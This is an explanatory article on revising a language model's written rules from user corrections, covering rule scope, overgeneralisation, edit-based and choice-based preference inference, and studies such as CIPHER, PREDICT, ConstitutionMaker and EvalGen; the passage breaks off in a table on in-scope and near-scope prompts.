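# Revising a language model's written rules from user feedback

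## How written rules are revised from feedback

Revising a language model's rules from feedback means changing the written instructions the model works under, but not the model itself, in response to a user's corrections. A correction is a message or edit in which the user shows that an output was not what they wanted. A rule is a sentence or short passage in ordinary language that specifies how the model should behave and, where needed, when, such as "use British spelling" or "ask before deleting files in the shared folder". The rule set is all the rules in force for a model or a user. An update is a single change to the rule set that results from a correction and adds, amends, replaces or removes a rule.

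The aim of revising the rules is for a user to have to correct a given fault only once. This sometimes fails because corrections are short and leave out much of what the user means, and because a model can have the right rule in its instructions and still break it.

### One round

The process runs in rounds. Write R_t for the rule set in force at round t, x_t for the task, y_t for the model's output and f_t for the user's feedback. Then

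R_(t+1) = U(R_t, x_t, y_t, f_t)

where U is whatever procedure turns the old rule set into the new one. In practice U is usually one or more further calls to a language model, with or without a person who approves the result. (Symbols differ between papers. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, whose test tasks later researchers have reused, write f_t for the preference that the system infers, not for the feedback.)

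Suppose a user asks her assistant to draft her weekly status email. The task x_t is "write this week's status email to the project team". The rules R_t contain nothing about length, and the model writes seven sentences. She replies with feedback f_t, "Too long. Keep it to three sentences." The model can shorten this email immediately, but deciding what rule to write down for next week is harder because her feedback could mean at least four things.

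| What she meant | Rule to write | Next week's status email | Email to a client about a contract | Report on the year's results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This email only | None | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| All status emails | "Keep status emails to three sentences." | Three sentences | No limit | No limit |
| All emails | "Keep emails to three sentences." | Three sentences | Three sentences | No limit |
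| Everything the assistant writes | "Keep everything you write to three sentences." | Three sentences | Three sentences | Three sentences |

A rule's scope is the set of tasks and situations in which the user wants it to apply. Next week's email will show whether she meant the rule for more than this one email, but not how much more, because a rule for status emails, a rule for all emails and a rule for everything give the same output on every status email she requests. Only a different kind of task reveals the difference between them, and by then a rule that is too broad may already have produced a three-sentence annual report, an error usually called overgeneralisation.

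After interpreting the feedback, the system proposes an update. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for coding agents, which are models that carry out programming tasks with some independence. A background program checks each user message for a correction that might matter again. If it finds one, it uses the recent conversation to work out what the user was referring to, extracts the behaviour she asked for along with its scope, conditions and exceptions, and compares the result with the stored rules. If the correction's meaning or scope stays unclear, it does not become an active rule. Under that policy, the complaint about the status email might well produce no rule until the user says more, which is the safe choice but may mean she has to complain twice.

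The simplest way to test the candidate rule is to run the model on a batch of tasks under R_t, run it again under R_t plus the candidate, and compare the results. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026), on prompts for correcting grammar, includes a strict procedure in which each iteration either adds one narrow rule or tightens one existing rule, and the proposer must state beforehand what gain to expect and what observation would count against the rule. If an iteration made two changes, it would be unclear which one had affected the score. If the candidate passes, it is added to the rule set. If it fails, the rules stay the same for the next round, so R_(t+1) equals R_t.

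The user in the example complained about the status email, but she could have deleted four sentences and sent it without comment. A stated preference is something the user has said they want, while an implied preference is something they want but show only through edits, choices or reactions. In their survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction using the terms "explicit" and "implicit", and observe that explicit signals are often very informative but rare. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) add in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that users may not list all their preferences in a prompt, or even be aware of them. A single message can contain both kinds, as in the complaint about the status email, where "three sentences" is a stated preference and the scope is an implied one.

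### Where rule sets live and who can change them

A correction can change only the rules that the user has some power over, and that depends on where those rules are.

The system prompt is text that the company deploying a model writes and places ahead of every conversation. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, quotes a rule from the prompt for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 that the model should leave out bullet points, headers, bold type and similar formatting when someone asks for minimal formatting. The company can change the prompt quickly, but users cannot change it and often cannot read it. Anthropic publishes its prompts, while Lawfare notes that other labs keep theirs private.

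A memory file belongs to one user and changes during ordinary use. When she makes a correction, the software writes a rule, and if the product allows it, she can also open and edit the file herself. A project's instruction file is kept with shared work, usually code, and the model reads it before starting a task on that project. Anyone with the right to edit the project can change this file, and the change affects every colleague who uses a model on the project. If the three-sentence rule went into the project's file, it would apply to people who never asked for it.

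OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, combines root-level rules with defaults that users or developers can override. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final text, and public feedback is one of several things that prompt revisions. A single user's complaint, if it has any influence on the document, is therefore one of many. Within a conversation, a hint from the user can change defaults on tone and style, but only an explicit instruction can override those on truthfulness and objectivity. A user who shortens every email without comment can lead the model to write shorter emails, but this should not change the model's account of the facts.

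The word "constitution" for a rule set goes back to *Constitutional AI*, by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022). These Anthropic researchers wrote roughly ten principles, had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers using a randomly chosen principle, and trained the model on the rewritten answers. A model then judged which of two answers better fitted a principle, and those judgements served as the reward for more training. The researchers chose the name partly because the list was short and partly to stress that a developer always chooses some principles, even if they stay hidden. They picked their own in a "fairly ad hoc" way and did not revise them in response to users' corrections. Anthropic has since replaced its list of standalone principles with a long document that explains its reasons, and uses it at various stages of training. *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution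 in latest article*, by Mor, Abend and colleagues, reports that the document dates from 21 January 2026 and is 84 pages long.

### Rewriting one answer, or retraining the model

Two other techniques also use feedback to improve outputs, and it is easy to confuse them with rule revision.

One is repeated revision of a single answer. In *SELF-REFINE*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had a single model write an answer, criticise it and rewrite it, for at most four iterations. With GPT-4, the preference score for dialogue responses rose from 25.4% to 74.6%. The solve rate on mathematics barely rose, from 92.9% to 93.1%, which the researchers attributed to models failing to spot their own errors. In the notation above, this method changes the answer y_t but not the rules R_t, so next week's status email would start out at seven sentences again. No user takes part either, so the model cannot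 learn that this particular reader wants three.

The other technique, training on feedback, does have a lasting effect. It changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, without producing a written record of what the model learned. Misra and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on logs of user edits, 20,000 for summaries and 10,000 for emails. Results varied by method and task. With a simulated user who corrected everything at once, the untrained model's summaries needed 0.95 word-level edits per word of draft. Training directly on the edited texts reduced this to 0.54. Training on pairs, with the edited text marked as better than the draft, raised it to 1.08 but gave the best result of any method on emails (0.34, against 0.51 untrained). Combining the two methods reduced the figure for summaries to 0.21.

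Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, needed far less data to adapt to one user. Their method works on the user's next message. The model goes back over each token (a word or piece of a word) of its earlier answer and computes

log p(token | task, next message) − log p(token | task).

Training makes a token less likely when the difference is negative, meaning the token looks like a mistake in light of the user's message, and more likely when the difference is positive. If a user asks for "YES or NO" and then complains about getting a full sentence, training makes the words after "YES" less likely. In a simulated test of writing style, judges preferred the trained model to its untrained version in over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions and in over 95% after 200.

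Written rules are much easier to read than what a model learns through Kleine Buening and colleagues' method. A user can see that "keep status emails to three sentences" is wrong and fix it, which is one reason Gao and colleagues give for learning preferences as text. Kleine Buening and colleagues can show which words in an answer a follow-up message counted against, which is useful but doesn't show everything the model learned from that message.

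Rules are also easier to reverse. Deleting a line removes that rule and leaves the others in place. Undoing a change to trained weights means either restoring a saved copy, which discards everything learned since, or training in the opposite direction. Training in the opposite direction works, at least in simulation. When Kleine Buening and colleagues flipped a user's preference after 250 interactions, the model soon reversed its behaviour, but the user had to keep supplying feedback.

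The cost argument for written rules over per-user training is weaker than it was. Gao and colleagues objected in 2024 that training separately for each of millions of users would be very expensive, and that changing a model after its safety tests might undermine the assurance those tests gave. Their own method, which stores inferred preferences as text, adds at most three model calls per round. Fifty interactions are far fewer than 20,000 logged edits, so the amount of data needed may no longer be the obstacle for simple preferences. The provider would still have to store and run different weights for each user. The safety concern remains, since Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell a well-meant signal from a hostile one. Written rules also have a drawback, which is that they lengthen the prompt on every later task.

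The best argument for training a model's weights is reliability. A written rule has no effect if the model doesn't follow it, and Zhou and colleagues measured only 55% compliance when they gave coding agents a full list of rules. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained a model that did as well as, and sometimes better than, one with the complete description of the user in its prompt. However, the trained model had only 4 billion parameters, the preferences concerned style, and a single other model both played the user and judged the results. Training also has side effects that adding a sentence to one user's file is less likely to have. After general training on real conversations, the same small model's score on a set of hard mathematics and coding prompts fell from 9.0 to 7.8.

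In practice, providers combine the two routes. People revise the text of the provider's document, and training then updates the model's weights to match, though OpenAI acknowledges that its models can lag behind the current version of its document.

### Simulated users and held-out cases

Most of the evidence on rule revision comes from experiments with simulated users rather than real ones. A simulated user is a language model or program that gives feedback based on hidden preferences. It is cheap to run and can give feedback for hundreds of rounds. The experimenter knows its exact preferences and can score results against them.

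Gao and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate a user. Each kind of document had its own hidden preference, such as bullet points and brevity for encyclopedia articles, and the assistant was never told which kind it was working on. The simulated user first checked whether the draft met the preference, and edited it only if it did not. The researchers added this check because GPT-4, when simply asked to edit, always changed something, even if the draft needed no changes. Misra and colleagues later added a "weak" user who acts on only some of the preferences each time, as someone in a hurry might. Zhou and colleagues wrote three user profiles that include conditions and exceptions.

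The hidden preferences of all these simulated users began as short written descriptions, so a written rule can always capture them in principle. A real person, however, may want something they could not put into words, or want different things on different days. Misra and colleagues used a different model as the user at test time and found that the main trends held. This makes it less likely that the results depend on the quirks of one model, but it provides little evidence about people, and they list a human study as future work.

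Held-out cases are test cases that the experimenter keeps apart from those used to write or choose the rules. Without them, a system that had only stored the right answers would appear to have learned something. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) used correct values for 299 questions as simulated corrections. The system derived reusable procedures from them (small programs, whereas other systems write sentences), and the researchers then tested it on 1,201 other questions. The share of fully correct answer tables rose from 52.6% to 68.5%. The researchers also repeated the experiment with corrections from only half of the medical trials, to check that the system had not memorised answers.

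Zhou and colleagues split their material by whole tasks and let the system learn from corrections on one part. They then froze the rules and tested them on the rest without further help from the user. Gao and colleagues did not split theirs and added up the edits over all 200 rounds. This is also a fair test, because the model writes each output before it sees feedback on that output.

The choice of held-out cases matters as much as having them. In the status email example, the rule "keep everything you write to three sentences" would get a perfect score on a test set containing only status emails. The set also needs some contract emails and annual reports to show that the rule fails on other kinds of writing.

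## Turning feedback into a statement of what the user wants

A system needs a statement of what the user wants before it can write a rule, but users seldom give one. They complain, approve, rewrite, edit or choose between options, and the system has to infer more from some of these reactions than from others.

Suppose a user tells a travel chatbot that she is planning a week in Japan, and it immediately answers with a seven-day itinerary full of museums. The table lists five ways she might react, starting with the one that usually gives the system the most information about what she wants.

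| Feedback | What she does | What a system can infer | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written critique | Writes "You didn't ask what I'm interested in" | The fault, in her own words | What the chatbot should ask, and in which conversations |
| Praise | Approves another reply, which asks about her budget | Something in that reply is worth keeping | Which part she liked, unless she gives a reason |
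| Rewrite | Replaces the itinerary with two questions about her interests | What a good reply looks like | Which differences between the two versions matter to her |
| Edit | Deletes the museums and sends the rest to her sister | The museums were worth the trouble of deleting | Why she deleted them, and whether she likes what she left |
| Choice | Picks itinerary B over itinerary A | B is better on balance | Which of the many differences decided it, and whether B is any good |

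The order is only a rough guide. Praise belongs near the top only when the user adds a reason, since a bare thumbs-up contains less information than a rewrite. A rewrite and an edit can look identical in a log, but a user rewrites a reply to show the chatbot what she wanted, whereas she edits one because she needs the text, and she stops when it is good enough to use.

### Critique, praise and rewriting

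Petridis, Donsbach and colleagues (2023) at Google built an early tool, *ConstitutionMaker*, for turning such reactions into rules, which they call "principles". They first watched eight professionals write rules for chatbots of their own choosing. The participants struggled to put a reaction into words and then to phrase an instruction that would prevent the fault. For example, someone could dislike that a chatbot hadn't introduced itself and still not know what to write. Rules generally worked better when they specified both an action and an occasion, such as a rule that the chatbot should introduce itself and state what it can help with at the start of the conversation.

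The researchers collected 79 rules from this stage. Some applied to every reply, such as a limit of 20 words. Others applied only under a condition, which could depend on the whole conversation ("after all the information has been collected"), on the user's latest message, or on what the chatbot was about to do, such as list suggestions. A user who criticises one reply rarely mentions a condition, so a system has to supply it.

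ConstitutionMaker shows three candidate replies at every turn of the conversation, and the user can respond to any of them in three ways:

- Kudos, meaning praise. A language model suggests three reasons why the reply is good. The user picks one or writes her own, and a further prompt turns the reason into a rule.
- Critique. The process is the same, except that the reasons explain why the reply is bad. The chatbot then produces new replies under the new rule.
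- Rewrite. The user changes the reply herself. The model first describes how the two versions differ and then writes a rule from that description. Rules captured the difference better with this intermediate step than without it.

The tool adds each rule to the chatbot's prompt. The user can edit the rule and rewind the conversation to see whether the replies change. Because the model's input also includes the conversation so far, it can turn a vague comment into a conditional rule. The Japan itinerary is based on a case from the study in which a participant complained that the reply ignored the user's interests. The tool wrote a rule that when the user mentions a location, the chatbot should ask about the user's interests before providing an itinerary. The participant had pointed out the problem, and the model added what the chatbot should do about it and when. She said the result matched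 what she had in mind.

For the main study, Petridis and colleagues recruited 14 professionals at a large technology company, all with some experience of writing prompts. Each spent 20 minutes with ConstitutionMaker and 20 with a simpler version that showed one reply at a time and left participants to write their own rules. Participants used each version with a different chatbot, either a holiday planner or a meal planner. The researchers balanced the order of the versions and their pairing with the chatbots, and encouraged everyone to write at least ten rules per chatbot.

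Twelve of the 14 participants preferred the full tool. On seven-point scales, participants rated it higher for producing rules that guided the chatbot effectively (5.79 against 4.0), for ease of turning feedback into rules (5.86 against 3.93) and for efficiency (5.86 against 3.64). They reported less mental effort with it (3.0 against 5.21). Ratings of whether the tool helped them think of more diverse rules showed no statistically significant difference. Participants wrote an average of 6.78 rules per chatbot with the tool and 4.42 without it.

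These results are all opinions or counts, and the researchers did not measure whether the finished chatbots behaved better. The design also cannot show which part of the tool helped, because the stripped-down version lacked both the extra replies and the automatic conversion. A longer list of rules is not necessarily an improvement either, since Petridis and colleagues warn that a model may stop applying older rules as new ones accumulate.

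Of the 95 rules participants wrote with the full tool, 40 came from praise, 28 from critique and 13 from rewriting, and participants typed the other 14 by hand. They picked a suggested reason for 37 of the 40 rules from praise, but wrote their own reason for 20 of the 28 from critique. Apparently, people more often had their own words for what was wrong with a reply than for what was right with it.

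A reason that a user picks from a list of suggestions may not be the real one. One participant asked which of several restaurants had the best thin-crust pizza, and the chatbot named one. He disliked the answer without knowing why, and chose the suggested complaint that it left out the other restaurants. The complaint became a rule about covering every item in a list. He said afterwards that the suggestions gave him at least one of many potential reasons for his dislike. The rule was therefore a plausible guess, and only later conversations could show whether it was right.

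Participants also had trouble getting rules to the right level of detail. Without the tool's help, one wrote that the chatbot should be "cognizant of the user's dietary preferences", when he meant that it should ask about preferences and allergies before planning meals. Vague rules like this often had no effect. With the tool, another participant praised a reply that asked about his budget, because he liked that the chatbot was gathering information before it recommended anything. The tool turned his praise into a rule to ask about the budget before offering holiday options. The chatbot then asked only about the budget, so it was worse at gathering information than before he praised it.

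Some rules were fine on their own but contradicted each other. One participant wanted more hotels and wrote a rule requiring at least ten recommendations. Later he wanted a decision and wrote a rule requiring exactly one, and the chatbot alternated between the two. He had judged one reply at a time, so he had no reason to look back at the earlier rule. Petridis and colleagues suggested that a model could compare rules in pairs and flag contradictions. In Trust Mediator, a workbench from 2026, the chatbot's owner instead inspects the principles as a whole. Someone who reads the two rules together can see that at least one needs a condition.

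### Inferring a preference from an edit

Many users just fix the draft and move on. Gao and colleagues designed their method for this kind of user. It consists of a framework called PRELUDE, which treats edits as evidence of a hidden preference, and an algorithm called CIPHER that works in five steps:

1. Describe. A language model compares its draft with the user's edited version and writes a short description of the preference that best explains the changes.
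2. Store. The system saves the description together with a vector, a list of numbers that represents the document the user was working on.
3. Retrieve. When a new document arrives, the system finds the stored documents that most resemble it. The experiments used either one or five.
4. Combine. If it has retrieved several descriptions, the model merges them into one.
5. Generate. The model writes the new draft with the merged description in its prompt.

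If the user changes very little, the system skips the description step and stores the preference it has just used. Otherwise the model would have to infer a preference from almost no edits and would wrongly conclude that the user had none.

CIPHER applies a description of a preference wherever a new document resembles the one the description came from. This avoids the difficult question of how to put the preference's scope into words, but it makes the result harder for the user to check. She can read that she prefers brief bullet points, but not when the system will act on that preference.

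The measure of success in PRELUDE is edit cost. For round t it is

c_t = Δ_edit(y_t, y′_t)

where y_t is the draft, y′_t is the user's version, and Δ_edit is the smallest number of tokens one has to insert, delete or replace to get from one to the other (the Levenshtein distance). Deleting four sentences of fifteen tokens each from a status email costs 60. The aim is to keep the sum over all rounds as low as possible.

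Gao and colleagues ran 200 rounds of summarising documents from five kinds of source and 200 rounds of writing emails from four kinds of notes. GPT-4 both wrote the drafts and simulated the user. News summaries, for instance, had to suit young children and tell a story, while emails about personal problems had to be informal, short and without a closing. The table gives the total edit cost for CIPHER and the methods they compared it with, averaged over three runs.

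| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| True preference supplied | 6,573 | 1,851 |
| CIPHER, five retrieved preferences | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| Five similar past edits shown in the prompt | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| The same, with the model first stating a preference | 40,747 | 24,292 |
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference for everything, revised each round | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| One preference for everything, from the first five rounds | 65,218 | 24,562 |

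For summaries, inferring a single preference for every kind of document was worse than learning nothing. Gao and colleagues suggest that this overgeneralisation can make the model specialise in that preference much more than the base model would, so the user has more to edit when the preference is wrong.

CIPHER had the lowest cost of any method that had to learn. By the figures in the table, it closed about 37% of the gap between no learning and the true preference on summaries, and about 72% on emails. A variant that used a different model to compare documents reduced the cost on emails further, to 8,391. CIPHER also used fewer tokens than showing past edits (300,000 against 800,000 on summaries), because a short description takes up less of the prompt than whole documents do.

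The descriptions were often wrong. For the version in the table, an inferred preference was closer to the true one than to those for the other kinds of document 48% of the time on summaries and 47% on emails. Guessing would give 20% and 25%, respectively. Most failures on summaries arose in the description step, where the model often missed that the user wanted short sentences or text that addressed the reader as "you". Other mistakes disappeared after more rounds. After 19 rounds, the description for encyclopedia articles included bullet points but also a question-and-answer style that the user had never wanted there, which was gone by round 124.

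The results of a small check with people agreed with the simulation. Seven evaluators compared 15 pairs of summaries, and the majority preferred CIPHER's summary to that of the method that shows past edits in 73.3% of pairs. Three people also edited a mixed set of 20 outputs. Their edits totalled 211 tokens on CIPHER's outputs and 98 on those written with the true preference. However, the researchers told these people which style to prefer, so the check shows that readers could recognise an assigned style in CIPHER's output, but not that CIPHER can infer what someone actually wants.

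### Problems with learning from edits

The variant of CIPHER with the lowest edit cost on emails also had the least accurate descriptions, at 36%. That is odd if edit cost measures how well a system understands the user. Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2024) found in *PREDICT* that edit cost and description accuracy were only weakly related on the PRELUDE test.

In one test, assistants wrote with every possible subset of the true preferences, from none to all. Those given more preferences should have needed fewer edits. The correlation between the accuracy measure and edit cost was −0.35 over both tasks, where −1 would be a perfect match, and close to zero (0.05) on emails alone. In a separate run on emails, an assistant given no preferences scored 25% for accuracy, while every method that learned preferences scored between 4% and 7%.

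Part of the problem is that edit cost counts tokens. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues had a model summarise an article about hot dogs as a haiku twice, with the same instructions. The two haiku were 17 tokens apart, but one of them was only 16 tokens from a plain one-sentence summary. By edit cost, that haiku was closer to the sentence than to the other haiku.

Learning from edits can also reinforce a system's mistakes. In one example, an assistant has wrongly inferred that the user likes a question-and-answer format, and writes its summary that way. The simulated user wants something suitable for young children. She simplifies the language but leaves the questions in place, although she writes ordinary paragraphs when she starts from the article. A system that learns from her edited version would treat the format as confirmed. Text that a user leaves alone is therefore weak evidence that she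 likes it. The simulated user also checks whether a draft is acceptable before editing it. A draft she accepts incurs no penalty, even if it meets only some of her preferences, so the system gets no signal that it should improve.

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also criticised the hidden preferences. Some, such as "skillful foreshadowing", had little visible effect on a summary, and others, such as "clear", described what a language model does anyway. The preferences for four of the five kinds of document included some form of brevity. Some kinds of document had six requirements, while another had one.

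The replacement test, PLUME, removes the editing. The user and the assistant each write their own text from the same material, and the assistant learns by comparing the two. Every hidden preference has four parts, chosen to overlap little and to differ from a model's default style. A language model then grades how well the assistant's text shows each part, from −2 to +2. With these changes, the correlation between the quality of the inferred preferences and the quality of the writing rose to 0.76. PLUME is a better test, but it does not solve the problem for someone who runs a real assistant, because users ask for drafts to avoid writing the text themselves, and what they send back will usually be an edit of the draft.

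PREDICT adds three steps to the kind of inference CIPHER does. First, it writes a new attempt using the preference it has just inferred, compares the attempt with the user's text, and refines the preference, doing this up to three times. Second, it splits compound preferences into parts, so that it can remove a wrong part and keep the others. Third, it checks each part against the user's other texts and discards any that those texts don't support.

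On a scale where an assistant given no preferences scores 0% and one given the true preferences scores 100%, PREDICT beat CIPHER by 41 points on the writing tasks. Most of that gain came from better-worded prompts. The researchers also tested CIPHER with PREDICT's prompts, and the published averages work out to about 32% for CIPHER, 63% for CIPHER with the new prompts and 73% for the full PREDICT method. The prompts therefore added roughly 31 points, and PREDICT's three new steps added roughly 10 more while using about six times as many tokens. Anyone who wants better inferences from edits should probably rewrite the prompt that asks for them before building anything more elaborate.

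Showing the model the user's past texts, with no inferred preference, reached about 78%. This worked best for preferences about form, such as writing in the style of a screenplay, which are easier to show than to describe. PREDICT did better on preferences about tone, such as a sharply critical one. Combining the two reached about 91%. A written rule may therefore need an example beside it when the preference concerns layout or structure. These results come from simulated users, and Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues leave a full-scale human trial to future work.

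### Inferring preferences from choices

When a user picks one output over another, a system has no edits to examine. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by reversing the procedure of Bai and colleagues. It starts from judgements about which answer is better and looks for principles that would explain them.

A language model sees pairs of answers, with the chosen one marked, and proposes principles that could explain each choice. The system groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group. It then applies each remaining principle to the pairs and keeps those that most often favour the chosen answer. To test the resulting short list, a model receives it along with the unmarked pairs and predicts which answer the person chose in each. If its predictions are much more accurate than chance, the list captures a real pattern in the choices.

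A statement that fits a user's choices may still misstate the reason for them. Suppose a user keeps choosing the longer of two answers because the longer ones happen to contain examples. "Prefer longer answers" and "prefer answers with examples" would predict her choices equally well, but only the second would be useful as a rule. More pairs of the same kind would not distinguish the two, so the system needs to show her a pair in which only the shorter answer has examples, or ask her why she chose as she did.

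A user's choice can fit more than one explanation. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. She probably wants small classes and probably doesn't care that Brown comes first in the alphabet, but either preference would explain her choice. Nothing in a statistical model favours the sensible explanation. To get candidate explanations, the paper's method has a language model list reasons for choosing either option in many pairs, then condense them into a few named dimensions. For films, these included emotional depth, action intensity and humour.

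The system estimates a weight for each dimension. If u is the list of differences between options a and b along the dimensions, and θ is the list of a person's weights, the probability that she picks a is

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ · u)).

So far this uses only her choices. After each choice, however, the system can also show her what it would infer, for example that she likes emotional films, and let her respond. Her responses give a second set of weights, θ̄, and the system looks for the θ that minimises

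(error in predicting her choices) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖².

The λ term keeps the weights small. The μ term pulls them towards what she said about herself. If μ is zero, her responses have no influence.

Wojtowicz and colleagues ran two pre-registered experiments, with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. Each person made 20 choices in one of three groups. The first group only made choices. The second also saw three inferences after every choice and could affirm or remove each one. The third saw three inferences as settings on a five-level scale, from "skip" to "love" for films, and could adjust them. The researchers tested accuracy by leaving out one choice at a time and predicting it from the others.

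In the group that only made choices, using the named dimensions instead of the same number of random directions in the data improved accuracy by 8.1 percentage points on dilemmas and 6.8 on films. The other two groups had the named dimensions from the start, so their results show what people's responses added. Affirming or removing inferences added 4.5 points on dilemmas but had no reliable effect on films (−0.7). Adjusting inferences added 2.3 points on dilemmas and 2.6 on films.

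At the end, each participant compared two summaries of her preferences, only one of which used her responses. In all four combinations of subject and response type, participants on average preferred the summary that used their responses. This includes the film group whose responses had not improved the predictions at all. That group also rated the predictions based on their responses as more accurate. These ratings are not fully comparable with the accuracy figures, because participants rated the system as it ran on the day, while the accuracy figures use values of λ and μ selected afterwards. But a user's approval of a description of herself does not show that it is correct, so a team that shows users their inferred preferences should also check those preferences against later choices.

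It is also uncertain how far this carries over to language model output. Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the method to model responses and found dimensions such as conciseness, structure and depth. These dimensions captured 6% of the variation between options, compared with 14% to 17% for dilemmas, films and wines, and the researchers did not test them with participants.

### Criteria drift and when to ask

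Users may not know what they want when asked. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found in *Who Validates the Validators?* that people often work out what they want while judging outputs, and called this criteria drift.

EvalGen is a tool that helps developers build automatic checks on a model's output. The developer writes criteria in ordinary language or accepts ones suggested by a model. EvalGen turns each criterion into several candidate checks, some in code and some as prompts for another model. Meanwhile, the developer marks sample outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that agree best with those marks.

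Nine practitioners who had built products with language models each tried it for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud. They checked a prompt that extracts up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets and describes them, without treating hashtags as names. They could start with criteria or with marking outputs, and only two marked outputs first.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a kind of bad output they had not expected, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first rejected any output with an extracted item that was not a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to accept those in which most items were proper nouns. Others became unsure what they meant by the rule on hashtags. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

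The hashtag rule also shows that people can state similar rules but want different things. All nine participants had some version of the rule, but one wanted the tool to ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another wanted it to extract "Nike" and drop the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the hashtag character. The check agreed with the second participant's marks but conflicted with those of the first, who had discovered what they wanted only after marking several outputs.

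The study is small, and the researchers supplied the task. It also cannot separate two explanations for the change over proper nouns. The participants may have realised that their original rule was too strict, or they may have settled for what the model could do. If they settled, a rule based on their later marks would build the model's weaknesses into the user's stated preferences. Either way, 40 minutes is a short time for someone's underlying wishes to change. The participants more likely changed how they described those wishes, which looks the same from outside.

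It makes sense to ask users what they want early, once they have seen a few outputs, and to treat their answers as provisional. Asking before the assistant has produced anything can settle plain facts about the task, but it is a poor way to learn the user's taste. One participant in the EvalGen study thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. Asking much later helps less, though. In the experiments by Wojtowicz and colleagues, people's responses to the system's inferences helped most when the system had seen only a few choices.

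Users can work out what they want more easily when they see several outputs side by side. A participant in the ConstitutionMaker study noticed that only one of three replies mentioned that a hike suited young children, and she realised that she wanted the chatbot to use what she had already told it. She said that when she saw only one reply, she sometimes didn't know what she was missing.

It also helps to ask users about one criterion at a time. Three of the nine EvalGen participants found it hard to keep every criterion in mind while giving a single verdict on an output, and a thumbs-down on the whole output does not show which criterion it failed. Users need to be able to change old answers, too. One participant twice marked an output as bad, despite not thinking it was, because they had marked similar outputs that way before. A system that learned from those marks would have learned a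 preference the participant no longer held.

Users will need to be asked some questions again. Shankar and colleagues point out that when people's criteria depend on the outputs they have seen, those criteria can shift whenever the outputs change, for example when a company replaces the underlying model. A user who accepted "most items are proper nouns" from a weak model might well insist that a better one produce only proper nouns.

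## Deciding what to write: a new rule, an amended rule or none

After a system works out what a user probably wants, it must decide whether and how to change the rule set. In the earlier example, a user received a seven-sentence status email and replied, "Too long. Keep it to three sentences." Whether her assistant should write a rule depends on how long she meant the limit to apply, which tasks she had in mind and what her rule set already contains. If her message doesn't make the duration or the tasks clear, the system can ask her, but each question takes some of the time the rule was meant to save.

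### One-off or lasting

Some corrections include their own time limit. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a programmer who tells an agent, "for this refactor only, add no dependencies". That instruction should lapse when the refactor is finished, whereas "in this project, do not add new dependencies" should become a rule straight away, without a second complaint. A one-off instruction can also contradict an existing rule without changing it. When a user who normally wants concise answers writes "be detailed this time", Zhou and colleagues' system treats this as a temporary exception. It changes the rule only if the user writes something like "from now on, be more detailed".

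To test this step alone, Zhou and colleagues took 24 behaviours from logs of past corrections and phrased each in eight ways, producing 192 instructions with known right answers. The system rejected all 48 instructions that concerned only the current task and held back all 24 that described a reusable behaviour but left unclear when it should apply. It stored 113 of the 120 that it should have stored. Two judges agreed that it had kept the intended behaviour, scope and conditions in 105 of those 120 cases, so by that standard about one lasting instruction in eight was missing or distorted. Of the three models they tried, two held back all 24 unclear instructions and Claude Haiku 4.5 held back 18.

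Real corrections are probably harder, because the researchers varied the wording to show how long each instruction should last. "Too long. Keep it to three sentences" contains no such clue, so the system has to guess from the task. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty, 2026) describes a software team whose engineers decide by asking, "Would this mistake plausibly recur in a different context?" Unlike a typo, the length of a weekly email passes that test, because another is due next week and she will probably find seven sentences too long then as well.

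### Scope and overgeneralisation

If the limit should last, the system has to choose its scope. Rules for status emails, for all emails and for everything the assistant writes would each fit her complaint, and so would rules that divide her work up differently:

- By recipient: "Keep emails to the project team to three sentences."
- By purpose: "When an email only reports progress, keep it to three sentences."
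- By occasion: "Keep regular weekly emails to three sentences."

Starting with a narrow rule is usually safer. If the rule is too narrow, a user who complained about a long email gets another one and complains again, which gives the system evidence that the rule should cover more. If the rule is too broad, the assistant may cut a contract email to three sentences, and she may send it without noticing that a condition is missing. Starting narrow does mean she may have to repeat herself once for each kind of email. Starting broad makes more sense for a preference such as British spelling, where a rule that is too broad does little harm.

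Even a narrowly worded rule can affect behaviour more widely than it should. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) tested 100 pieces of feedback that should apply only in some contexts, such as an instruction to answer specific Python coding questions with nothing but code. It tested each one on prompts at different distances from its scope. The table shows some of the Python prompts, with equivalents for the status email.

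| Prompt | For the Python rule | For "Keep status emails to three sentences" |
|---|---|---|
| In scope: the rule applies | "Write a basic Queue class in Python." | This week's status email |
| Near scope: similar on the surface, but the rule does not apply | "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?" | An email asking a client about the status of a contract |
| Out of scope: unrelated | "When did the Haitian revolution begin?" | A packing list |

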